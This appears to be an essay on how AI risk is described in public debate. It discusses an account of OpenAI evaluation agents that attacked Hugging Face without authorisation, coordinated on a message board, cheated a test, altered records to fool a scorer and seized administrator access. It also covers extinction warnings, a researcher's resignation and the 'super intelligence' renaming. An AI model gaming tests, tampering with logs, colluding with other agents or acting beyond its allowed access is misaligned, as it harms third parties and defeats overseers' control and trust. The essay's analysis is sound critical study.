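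On July 29, Fortune (2026) gave an early version of this description, telling readers that the AI "didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". But four weeks later, METR reported that agents had recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. Simon Willison's (2026) phrase "accidental attack", in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, covers both OpenAI's staff, for whom the event was an accident, and the agents, which carried out an attack.

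### The case against dramatic language

Buckley advised against the term "rogue AI" because the models had not developed an agenda of their own or decided to rebel. METR's findings mostly support his view, but that doesn't mean people should worry less. A reader of an essay by Cal Newport pointed out that the AI in the paperclip thought experiment doesn't rebel either. It makes paperclips, as its makers asked, and ignores everything they forgot to mention.

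*Has AI Gone Rogue?*, an essay by the computer scientist Newport, is mainly about blame. Newport explains that an agent of this kind is a loop in which a program prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out, sends the result back and repeats. The model has learned to produce plausible text, and a plan to steal the answers is plausible text. Newport compares this to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog. If the dog jumped the fence and damaged cars, people would say it was stupid to attach something dangerous to an unpredictable animal, not that the dog had gone rogue.

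The comparison assigns responsibility correctly, but some of the facts behind it are wrong. Staff investigated alerts in June and July and let the tests continue, which arguably makes OpenAI look worse than Newport's claim that nobody tried to monitor the system. The behaviour was also not merely unpredictable, because training had rewarded cheating. Newport also argues that a junior engineer would understand that stealing the answers defeats the purpose of a test, whereas a language model has no such grasp of norms. However, the agents mentioned the norm in their notes before setting it aside, which complicates his argument.

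Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues more broadly that words borrowed from human minds distort people's understanding, misdirect public concern and derail law. The first example is "artificial intelligence", a term John McCarthy chose in 1955, largely to distinguish his research from the rival field of cybernetics. People have measured computers against human minds ever since. Another is "hallucination", which implies that a chatbot normally perceives the truth and has suffered a lapse, although the program produces true and false sentences in the same way. Sinha also counts "sandbox breakouts" and "rogue agency", two phrases from coverage of the breach, among these misleading terms.

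The point about "hallucination" is good, because a user who thinks a chatbot's errors are lapses will trust it the rest of the time. The claim about the breach is harder to assess, because the experiment by Hou and colleagues was inconclusive on the fear of losing control of language models, the fear that "rogue" is most likely to affect. In Sinha's own summary of the breach, agents also "bypassed" barriers and "tampered" with logs. It is difficult to describe what happened without verbs like these.

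The most useful criticism is about how to respond to the breach. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write that AI safety researchers largely see the breach as a crisis of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, while security specialists largely see a company that skipped basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology", agree with the security specialists that this is "primarily a security story". They object that safety researchers treat rogue agents as catastrophic in themselves, and they want people to identify specific dangers, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and build defences against each.

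They want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They think known control methods would have prevented this attack, but they say that controlling more capable agents is still an unsolved problem. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to risks that arise before a product's release.

One of their reassurances is that agents' misbehaviour came to light while the agents were still bad at hiding their traces. But the agents' failure to hide from people is poor evidence of how well they would do if they tried, because in the cases METR saw, agents that tried to alter their records were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people.

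### What flat language leaves out

The headline of OpenAI's first announcement (2026) referred to a "security incident during model evaluation", which did not reveal that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. Its technical report later called the agents' actions "unintended" and "a byproduct" of their attempts to solve the test. Both descriptions are accurate, but they draw attention away from the people who approved the restart on July 7. Critics worry that the word "rogue" shifts blame from the company to the machine, but bland language can shield the company from blame just as well.

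Describing the breach as a badly set up test also hides the coordination among the agents. OpenAI's report describes the attack as the first known case of "an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and when METR picked 30 agents at random, nine had received work that originated with it. When agents were running out of time, others recruited them for experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own results. The agents had rules for vetoes and for who was in charge of what. METR believes they reached some results that no agent could have reached alone. Once the attack was under way, over 90 percent of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined in. Someone who hears only about a badly set up test has no reason to ask what happens when agents that are supposed to be separate can communicate, which any good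 remedy has to address.

METR's report is full of motive words such as "believed", "hoped" and "realized", and Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says in a summary of the findings that the agents used the message board to "help each other cheat". Such words can be shorthand for something measurable. If the agents had only been searching for answers, they should have stopped when they had them, which was within hours. They went on for days, and the explanation is that they believed a scorer would read their records. That claim also predicts that they would try to alter the records, which they did. It would be hard to explain the attack without "believed" or a longer phrase that means the same.

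Other motive words are less useful for predicting what the agents did. METR says that agents "expressed great excitement" when they found the message board, and one wrote "OH MY GOD!" METR's phrase fairly describes the text the agents wrote. Whether anything in the model resembles excitement is a separate question, and the answer would not change any prediction about the attack.

METR's evidence has limits too. It comes largely from the notes that models write as they work through a task. There were far too many for three people to read, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, do much of the reading. METR warns that the model may have made agents' reasoning look better than it was, or their work look more impressive and better organised. OpenAI also chose the dates that METR could examine, and it commented on the report's tone and emphasis before publication.

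Some investigators used stronger language when they wrote for themselves. One of them, in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the breach "a major warning shot" that might be the last. OpenAI has used the same phrase. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* examines how far the incidents support the larger claim that AI may become difficult to control. The incidents support it to some extent, because agents got past barriers that OpenAI had just repaired. Any claim about how much worse later systems will be is a forecast, but "warning shot" presents it as part of the event.

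The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went much further in a widely read post about "secret AI civilizations" that rose and fell inside OpenAI. The neuroscientist Anil Seth called the post "dangerously misleading", and *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) agreed. Patel was right that agents had started again after OpenAI wiped a message board on July 6, and they had set up another by July 8. But the activity METR studied lasted less than a week, and all of it was for an exam. Seth accepted that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things", so he objected to the language, not to the need for better testing.

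### Inquiries and later reporting

By early November, a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were looking into the breach. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, complain that much of the public language around these inquiries treats the agents as rogue. They argue that investigators who begin by asking why a model behaved as it did will build the company's defence. They would start with the managers' decisions, and they describe the missed warnings from May to July to show where investigators should look.

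The timeline is persuasive, but the argument assumes that questions about the model distract from the company. In this case they also concern the company, because OpenAI trained the model and its own report says that training rewarded cheating. Nguyen and colleagues also say that an AI's outputs are "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans". That is true as a claim about responsibility, but it doesn't explain why 700 agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, also rejects "going rogue" but offers a better replacement, "delegated discretion", meaning the freedom a company gives its agents to choose a course of action. The phrase acknowledges that the agents made choices and that OpenAI had given them the freedom to do so.

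By late November, writers were still describing the breach in different ways. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said the agents "escaped, broke into Hugging Face, but came back" and seized much of OpenAI's computing systems. OpenAI's report does describe agents gaining administrator access to some of its research infrastructure in the week after the attack. But "came back" implies that the agents had left OpenAI's computers, when they had been running there all along.

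The same article reports that a United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control more carefully, as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The August reports show that OpenAI failed to direct the agents, which ignored their instructions, and failed to constrain them even after the repairs of early July. Nguyen and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. OpenAI did stop the agents, however, by ending the tests within about a day of the alert on July 19. When its staff considered stopping a run on June 27, they decided that they didn't need to.

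## Why warnings of extinction are dismissed as marketing, fiction or incitement

Many people judge a warning that AI could wipe out humanity by who is giving it and why, because it is a forecast and there is no record of events to check. Investigators had such a record for the attack on Hugging Face, which they could reconstruct from the agents' own messages.

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to make preventing extinction from AI a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The *Statement on AI Risk* says in its preamble that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the organisers hoped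 a short text would open up discussion. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline the same day whether the statement was a marketing ploy.

### Why some people disagreed with the statement

Rethink Priorities, a research group, polled American adults a few days later and found that 59 percent agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a further survey by the group, which asked another 1,101 American adults to explain their answers. One researcher sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed, and another checked the sorting. They counted only reasons people had written down, and a comment could count under several headings.

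| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed (percent) |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0 |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4 |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6 |
| Humans will keep AI under control | 8.8 |
| AI has benefits | 8.8 |
| AI is not capable of it, for example because it isn't sentient | 5.0 |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9 |
| AI has no body | 0.6 |

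Only about ten people mentioned science fiction, and the list has no category for people who thought the signatories were advertising their products. Perhaps that suspicion was more common among journalists than among the public, or it has spread since. People also don't always know their own reasons. In Thibodeau and Boroditsky's crime experiment, hardly anyone named the metaphor as an influence.

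Much of the disagreement was about the comparison with nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad," one person wrote. The word "alongside" in the statement can mean that AI is as important as nuclear war, or only that it belongs on the same list, and somebody who rejects the first meaning may accept the second. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) encouraged the stronger reading by describing the risk in its headline as "on Scale with Nuclear War". As Rethink Priorities points out, people who think nuclear war is worse may still want action on AI. Researchers could measure how much of the disagreement the comparison causes by giving half of a new sample the statement without it.

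Among those who disagreed, 43 percent of the younger half said that other problems mattered more, compared with 28 percent of the older half. Many of these younger people named climate change, which the statement leaves out. The researchers found this age difference while exploring the data, so it needs confirmation.

Most of these people had a reason that someone could argue with, and a few had made factual mistakes. One wrote that AI "will only do as programed", but the agents that attacked Hugging Face had instructions to do something else. Another couldn't get Siri to take dictation and concluded that the danger was a long way off. That was a fair judgement of Siri, but Siri's limits are weak evidence about later systems.

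### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that his announcement had more than 150 million views within two days.

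Coxon's most widely spread line was that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* left out who held that belief, which turned Coxon's report of his colleagues' opinions into a forecast of his own. He does share their fear, but a claim about what they believe needs different evidence from a claim about what AI could do.

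There is decent evidence that some senior people believe the warnings. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* quotes Samuel Marks, another Anthropic research leader, as saying that concern tends to rise with seniority. But statements from two colleagues don't show how widespread the belief is, and Coxon himself wrote that many people at OpenAI had not fully taken in what was at stake. Hubinger's estimate also covers the period to 2036, about six years longer than Coxon's.

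Coxon offered less evidence for the forecast itself. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction because they aren't intelligent enough to outsmart people at that level. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he fears a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. He pointed to the speed of recent progress, the Hugging Face breach and colleagues who call the next year or two "crunch time". The breach is good evidence that agents will attack a company nobody told them to attack, but it is much weaker evidence that a later system will escape all human control, and almost no evidence of when that would happen.

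Coxon's charge of irresponsibility also rests more on his judgement than on anything he saw. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried that the pressure to win would make companies cut corners, and he regards joining the race at all as a reckless gamble.

Politicians reacted quickly. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, called the subject "scary stuff" on a daytime talk show, and Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, invited lawmakers to a private briefing. Others proposed a special session of Congress, a federal AI agency or a compulsory "kill switch". *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, found little sign that any of these proposals would become law. President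 Trump told reporters he was not concerned about extinction but was worried about losing to China, according to The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules*. China dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering".

Gizmodo was "gobsmacked" by the reaction to what it called "not-at-all breaking news". Hinton, Bengio and three company heads had indeed signed a warning about extinction more than three years earlier. But Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) suggests that millions of people had only just discovered that leading researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction.

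That doesn't explain why they learned of it from Coxon. His wording was blunter than that of the 2023 statement ("kill us all" instead of "extinction"), he had given up a job, and his resignation followed a summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. All three factors were present at once, so the episode can't show how much the wording contributed.

Forlini complained that Coxon left the public anxious without telling them what to do. Coxon did propose measures, including a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, but he addressed his main appeal to researchers at the labs. A reader with no connection to an AI company could agree with him completely and still have nothing to do about it.

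### Warnings as advertising

Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, replies in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that it can be both alarmist and a form of advertising. He argues that AI companies need huge investments, that investors will pay such sums only for an extraordinarily powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation. He also suggests that AI this powerful could surely handle routine work such as email. He accepts that the risks may be real, and thinks the warnings help sell AI whether or not anybody intends them to.

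In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that takes a company's boasts about its product at face value and presents them as dangers. He mainly targeted outsiders, such as writers who accepted that social media companies could manipulate people almost at will and condemned them for it. Cal Newport makes a similar complaint about insiders in PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026), where he calls industry leaders' warnings about their own technology misleading.

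Vinsel's word fits a warning that depends on a company's own claims about what its product can do. It fits the Hugging Face breach less well. Although OpenAI invited the investigators and limited what they could examine, they worked for other organisations, and the victim was another company.

Big Technology, a newsletter about the industry, rejects the marketing explanation because the warnings invite hearings, pauses and obstacles to new data centres just when AI companies need rapid growth to justify their valuations. "If it's a marketing attempt, it's a massive failure," it says. It also thinks the uproar might damage both companies' plans to go public.

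Anthropic's share sale went ahead in November. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that it valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and a related headline calls the $81 billion offering the biggest ever. The warnings evidently didn't frighten investors away, so they look less costly than Big Technology had feared. But nobody knows what investors would have paid without them, and in September some had talked of a valuation of $2 trillion. Serazio could cite the record sale as evidence that the pitch worked, while Big Technology could blame the panic for the half-trillion-dollar shortfall.

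Serazio's own research provides some evidence against his view. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The commercials he describes offer help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies. If companies believed that talk of extinction attracted ordinary customers, their advertisements would probably at least hint at it. Investors may be different. To test this, researchers could give professional investors the same description of an AI company, add a warning from its staff for half of them, and ask everyone what they would pay for the shares.

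Some AI enthusiasts see Coxon's resignation as part of a coordinated plot to win regulation that would favour the biggest companies. In a Wall Street Journal profile, republished by the Hindustan Times as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in the AI safety community for advice. Those people, including researchers at nonprofits that have warned of catastrophe for years, quickly spread his message. The publicity was therefore partly coordinated, as it is in most campaigns, but that is poor evidence that Coxon invented his fears or that a company planned his exit.

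In a television interview transcribed in Grabien's *Fmr. Anthropic Researcher*, Coxon insists that his former colleagues are sincere when they ask for regulation. He says they feel compelled to race and would welcome an international body that slowed everyone down. A company can want such rules out of fear and also expect to do well under them. The text of a particular rule is better evidence of whether it favours large companies than anyone's account of motives.

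### Stories supplied by the industry

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Ball argues that the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. He says technology companies took advantage of a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines and cultivated a myth of "super-smart men" whose creations are beyond the rest of us. Calling AI dangerous then also flatters its makers. The belief that technical progress is inevitable leaves the public with nothing to do but be afraid. Ball thinks the industry has come to believe the story too.

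He is most convincing when he objects that journalists assumed Coxon and Hubinger must know best because they build the technology. Skill at training a model doesn't make somebody good at predicting how governments will respond to it, or whether a future system could defeat every attempt to stop it. Big Technology similarly warns that Hubinger's "10 percent" makes a guess look like a calculation. A number still conveys how worried somebody is better than "a serious risk", which could mean anything from one in a thousand to one in two. But Hubinger didn't show how he arrived at his estimate, so it deserves about as much weight as an informed person's hunch.

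Ball's history of the story doesn't support his claim that the industry imposed it. He mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded, and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who also regularly warned about AI. Hinton had worked in the industry but left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. The story also seems to have influenced people in the industry. According to the Wall Street Journal profile, Coxon came across Bostrom's book at school, years before he worked for an AI company. The companies did give the story a larger audience, and Ball may be right that it flatters them.

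Ball also says that the real counterargument is about the framing, not the probabilities. Criticism of the framing can show that the story leaves out who profits, who decides and what harm is happening now, but it can't show that the danger is small. To show that, a critic has to say where the argument fails, for example by explaining why AI systems won't be able to improve themselves without human help.

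The same goes for the charge of science fiction. A resemblance to a film is not evidence for or against a prediction. Coxon invited the charge when he said that the development of AI "doesn't look that different" from *The Terminator*, as CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) reports. The resemblance may still affect listeners, because the film's robots are conscious soldiers who resent humans, and people who know that chatbots are not like that may conclude that there is nothing to fear. Admitting the resemblance may still help, as Engagious suspected it did in its August script.

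### Rhetoric and violence

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then tried to break into the company's headquarters. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, argues that talk of an AI apocalypse may be making such attacks more common. According to Abrams, before the attack the suspect told a podcast that AI would probably end the human race, and he had a manifesto listing AI leaders to kill. Abrams also mentions the Zizians, a group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity.

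Abrams calls the man a suspect but writes as though his guilt and motives were settled. A court must decide his guilt. Even a conviction would not settle the argument about rhetoric, because a trial can establish what he did and intended, but not what he would have done if he had never heard a warning about AI.

A single case can show that a warning of extinction can lead to violence. To show that such warnings increase violence, researchers would need to compare the number of attacks with the number that would have happened without the warnings, and some of Abrams's own examples suggest that the link is weak. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, spent nearly 20 years sending bombs in the name of stopping modern technology, long before anyone at an AI company warned of extinction. In a 2022 poll, nearly 40 percent of Americans said they were living in the end times, and almost none of them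 have attacked anyone over it.

But a warning that reaches a large audience could be deadly even if its effect is tiny. If it reached 100 million people and moved one in 50 million to violence, it would produce two attackers. No survey could detect an effect that small, so a lack of survey evidence shouldn't reassure anybody.

Abrams wants AI leaders to be open about the risks and to base what they say on facts instead of fear. This is good advice if it concerns wording. But Abrams's examples of apocalyptic rhetoric include Altman's remark to a Senate subcommittee that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong", and a blog post in which Anthropic called for slower development so that humans don't lose control of AI systems. It is hard to see how to state those fears more calmly. If they count as apocalyptic, the objection is to the content, and someone who believes AI could end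 humanity has no acceptable way to say so. None of the statements Abrams quotes from AI leaders calls for violence, and Abrams doesn't accuse the speakers of inciting it.

Whether a warning leads somebody to commit a crime has no bearing on whether it is true. But the risk that it might gives speakers a reason to choose their words carefully, and perhaps to answer Forlini's question about what people should do. People who believe the world is about to end may be more dangerous if they know of no lawful way to help, such as attending meetings, although nobody in this dispute has tested that.

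### When motive is evidence

A speaker's motive matters most when listeners have only the speaker's word. By Bayes's rule, the weight of testimony depends on how many times more likely the speaker would be to say it if it were true than if it were false.

Suppose, for illustration, that a listener thinks there is a 50 percent chance that researchers at AI companies privately fear extinction. If they do, a colleague who resigns has a 60 percent chance of saying so. If they don't, a colleague with nothing to gain might still say so by mistake 5 percent of the time. The statement is therefore 12 times as likely if the fears exist, and hearing it should make the listener about 92 percent sure that they do. If the colleague stood to gain from saying it, the 5 percent might become 30. The statement would then be only twice as likely if the fears exist, and the listener should be only about 67 percent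 sure.

Coxon's finances are therefore relevant to what he reports about his colleagues. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, but The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* notes that he still had shares in OpenAI. When a Stanford professor asked him in November why he hadn't given them up, he answered, "I like money, bro," and agreed that it was "blood money", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. After several days of ridicule, he promised to donate the shares' full value to AI safety organisations.

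The shares are weaker evidence about his honesty than the people who ridiculed him implied. If warnings reduce the value of AI companies, he was speaking against his own interest, which should make him more believable. If Serazio is right and warnings increase it, he had a reason to exaggerate. Big Technology mentions another possible motive, that people who speak out against AI companies can get podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, but adds that this doesn't invalidate what they say.

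Coxon's motive matters much less in judging the forecast. He says he revealed no company secrets, and anyone can examine the argument about self-improving systems without trusting him. His sincerity would show only that he believes the argument, and sincere people are often wrong. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, calls the whole episode "an op" but says that the concerns "still should be taken seriously", even if people raised them for bad reasons.

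A speaker with a stake in the outcome can also mislead by choosing which true facts to mention. Suspicion gives listeners a reason to look for what is missing, such as incidents that a company hasn't disclosed or tests that its models passed. Listeners should be suspicious of reassurance too. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said he admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. AI companies would buy fewer of Nvidia's chips if they slowed down, so Huang's argument needs checking for the same reason as the argument of Coxon, who has shares.

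People who take the warnings seriously can make the same mistake about those who don't. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, compares the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to cockroaches, because where you see one there are usually more. The list of incidents is good evidence that companies have repeatedly lost control of their agents. But the word "deniers" groups people who dispute that with people who accept it but still doubt that AI will cause human extinction, and the label gives the second group no reason to change their minds.

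## How "superintelligence" and "race" turned a danger into a goal

Some people who hear that AI could become powerful enough to end humanity believe the claim about its power but are not frightened by it. They want their own company or country to have that power first. The word "superintelligence" has been as useful to them as to the people who warn about the danger.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the word widely known with his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*. He argued that the first superintelligence might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world, and that its makers would find it very hard to give it goals compatible with human survival. He compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb. But he also thought that a superintelligence under control could bring enormous benefits, and he proposed that people should build one only for the good of all humanity.

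AI companies took up the hopeful half of this before any government did. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was starting to aim for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". That summer Meta set up a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Mark Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone. In October the Future of Life Institute used the same word for something it wanted to prohibit. It began collecting signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public supported it.

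President Trump was, as Sinha notes, far from the first to use the term when he addressed the United Nations General Assembly on September 22, 2026. But he changed what it refers to. He announced that the American government would use "super intelligence" for everything others call AI, saying that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". RedState's *Trump* (2026), a partisan report that quotes the speech at length, reports that he told the delegates that "whoever wins super intelligence, wins", and that the United States would "encourage it, not rein it in".

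The speech celebrated AI and dismissed warnings about it. According to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026), Trump said that the people now warning that AI will kill everyone are the same ones who said global warming would kill everyone in 12 years. Climate scientists made no such forecast; the 12-year figure goes back to a 2018 UN report on how quickly countries would have to cut emissions to limit warming to 1.5 degrees. Even if climate scientists had raised a false alarm, that would be little evidence about whether AI systems can escape control. Trump did acknowledge some risk, adding that "we have to be careful" and that the Department of Justice would keep watch.

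### What the new name covers

A week later Trump signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints the text. The stated reason is that the new term better captures the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. The order's statement of purpose mentions "limitless opportunities" but no dangers. In June, Trump still used the old name in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), where he refused to "stifle" innovation. The new order uses the same verb.

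The order does not change the legal definition, so for now "Super Intelligence" means what "artificial intelligence" already meant in federal law. Business Today's *AI is like fake news* explains that this is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people. That presumably includes Netflix's film recommendation program. AI researchers reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any that exists.

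Critics complained mainly about exaggeration. The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* quotes Simon Coghlan, who lectures on digital ethics in Melbourne, as saying that the term overstates what AI can do now, and the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who called it "just marketing". The term creates a more serious problem for the debate about existential risk. If the recommender and the hypothetical system share a name, a warning that superintelligence is dangerous sounds silly, while the claim that it is useful sounds obvious. An official who wants to write that today's systems are manageable but that a superintelligence might not be no longer has a separate word for the hypothetical system.

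Hindustan Times presents the change as an attempt to improve the technology's reputation, at a time when 71 percent of people in a Quinnipiac University poll wanted stricter guardrails and 73 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community. A new name is unlikely to change either view much, and "super" might even make the technology more frightening. When researchers changed only the wording of texts on other political topics, support for policies barely moved, and a new name won't lower the electricity bills that lead some people to oppose data centres.

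The order's direct legal effect is small too. The law firm Arnold & Porter concludes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order changes no statute, puts no duty on private parties and contains no penalty. But the order did require the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition within 60 days. If Congress adopted one, it could change which products fall under laws that now refer to artificial intelligence, and the choice of word would then have consequences regardless of how readers interpret it.

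Trump has gone much further than the order in promoting the new name. On October 8 he wrote that the White House considers anyone who uses the old term to be "THE ENEMY". RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that later that month he promised to ban the old term from "all relevant documents, and everything else". In late November he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, would soon make the new term compulsory, although the Tamil newspaper Maalaimalar's *ஏஐ-க்கு விடைகொடுத்து எஸ்ஐ-க்கு வரவேற்பா?* found no sign of a proposed rule. A person who writes "AI" or "SI" in Washington now probably reveals something about their politics before making any claim about the technology.

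#### An accord about danger under a hopeful title

On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord has the new word in its title, but it is mostly about what could go wrong. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the companies agree to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical threats and to stop them from hacking into other systems "in unintended ways". Each company is to have an internal team that checks these controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees both.

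The accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility. Still, the accord's title does not show that Trump, who mocks warnings about AI, signed a list of precautions against it.

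China accepted the talks but kept its own name for them. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that after President Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. The Chinese foreign ministry said China "respects the US side's wording", which falls well short of adopting it (quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*). Two days later, a ministry spokesman referred to the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

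The plainer name has the advantage that it doesn't imply either side has a superintelligence or is about to. But the two governments agreed to meet without agreeing on what to call the subject. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expects the talks to cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Those are close to the dangers people first associated with the word "superintelligence".

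### One claim about power, two verdicts

Basu reports that Anthropic, in its leaked share prospectus, described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and also warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The two statements are consistent, because a technology powerful enough to transform the economy can also do great damage.

A little algebra shows why talk of power settles nothing by itself. Suppose that a system brings a benefit B if its makers keep control of it and does harm H if they don't, and that the chance of keeping control is p. Let k stand for how powerful the system is, and suppose that more power increases the benefit and the harm in the same proportion. The expected value of building it is

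k × [pB − (1 − p)H],

which is positive only if

p > H ÷ (B + H).

The power k has dropped out. If the harm would be nine times as large as the benefit, building the system is a good bet only when the chance of control is above 90 percent, however powerful it is. More power makes a good bet better and a bad bet worse. An enthusiast and a pessimist can therefore agree completely about k and disagree about p, and a speech that dwells on k will leave both of them more certain than before. (If more powerful systems are also harder to control, as Bostrom feared, then p falls as k rises and the pessimist gains ground.)

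"Whoever wins super intelligence, wins" implies that whoever builds the system will control it, because a winner holds the prize. Bostrom's main worry was that nobody would control it, including the people who built it. This is a disagreement about a fact, and the verb "win" makes it hard to notice. Amodei told reporters at the White House that "we can win safely", according to The Tribune's *Inaugurating the era of Super Intelligence*. He kept the verb but added the missing condition of safety.

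### Is it a race?

Official policy used the language of racing before it adopted the new name. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has "Winning the Race" above its title, and in its foreword Trump describes global competitors who "race to exploit these technologies". The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an order issued that November, says America is "in a race for global technology dominance".

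Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, had warned against this language in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They argued that talk of a race for supremacy could make governments more fearful and less willing to cooperate, even if nobody was yet racing. If a real race followed, developers would be tempted to skimp on safety, and the winner might gain too much power over everyone else. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted people to talk about AI as a shared project for the common good instead.

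A serious objection is that the rivalry exists whatever anyone calls it, so China would not change course if Americans stopped saying "race". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would give a state an overwhelming military advantage and that China would try hard to get it. He argued that a comfortable American lead was the best hope for safety, because only a country well ahead can risk slowing down. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said the consensus at the White House lunch was that American leadership in AI "is the most important thing for national security".

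Both sides may be partly right, since a metaphor can describe a rivalry and also worsen it. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The Soviet Union was a real rival with real missiles, but the United States turned out to be ahead, and the alarm helped speed up the building of missiles. It is sensible to judge each implication of the race metaphor separately.

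#### Rivals

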